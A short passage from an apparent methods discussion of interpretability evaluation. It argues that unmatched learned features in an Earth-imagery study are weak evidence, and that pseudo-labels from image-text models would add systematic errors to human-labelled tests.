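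A poor match is therefore weak evidence against a single feature. Unmatched features are not necessarily undiscovered concepts either, because about three quarters of the features with random decoder directions in the Earth study also matched nothing. Klotz and colleagues suggest using image-text models to extend the list of attributes. This would leave fewer concepts unannotated, but the models' pseudo-labels would bring systematic errors into a test whose main advantage was that people had supplied the labels.
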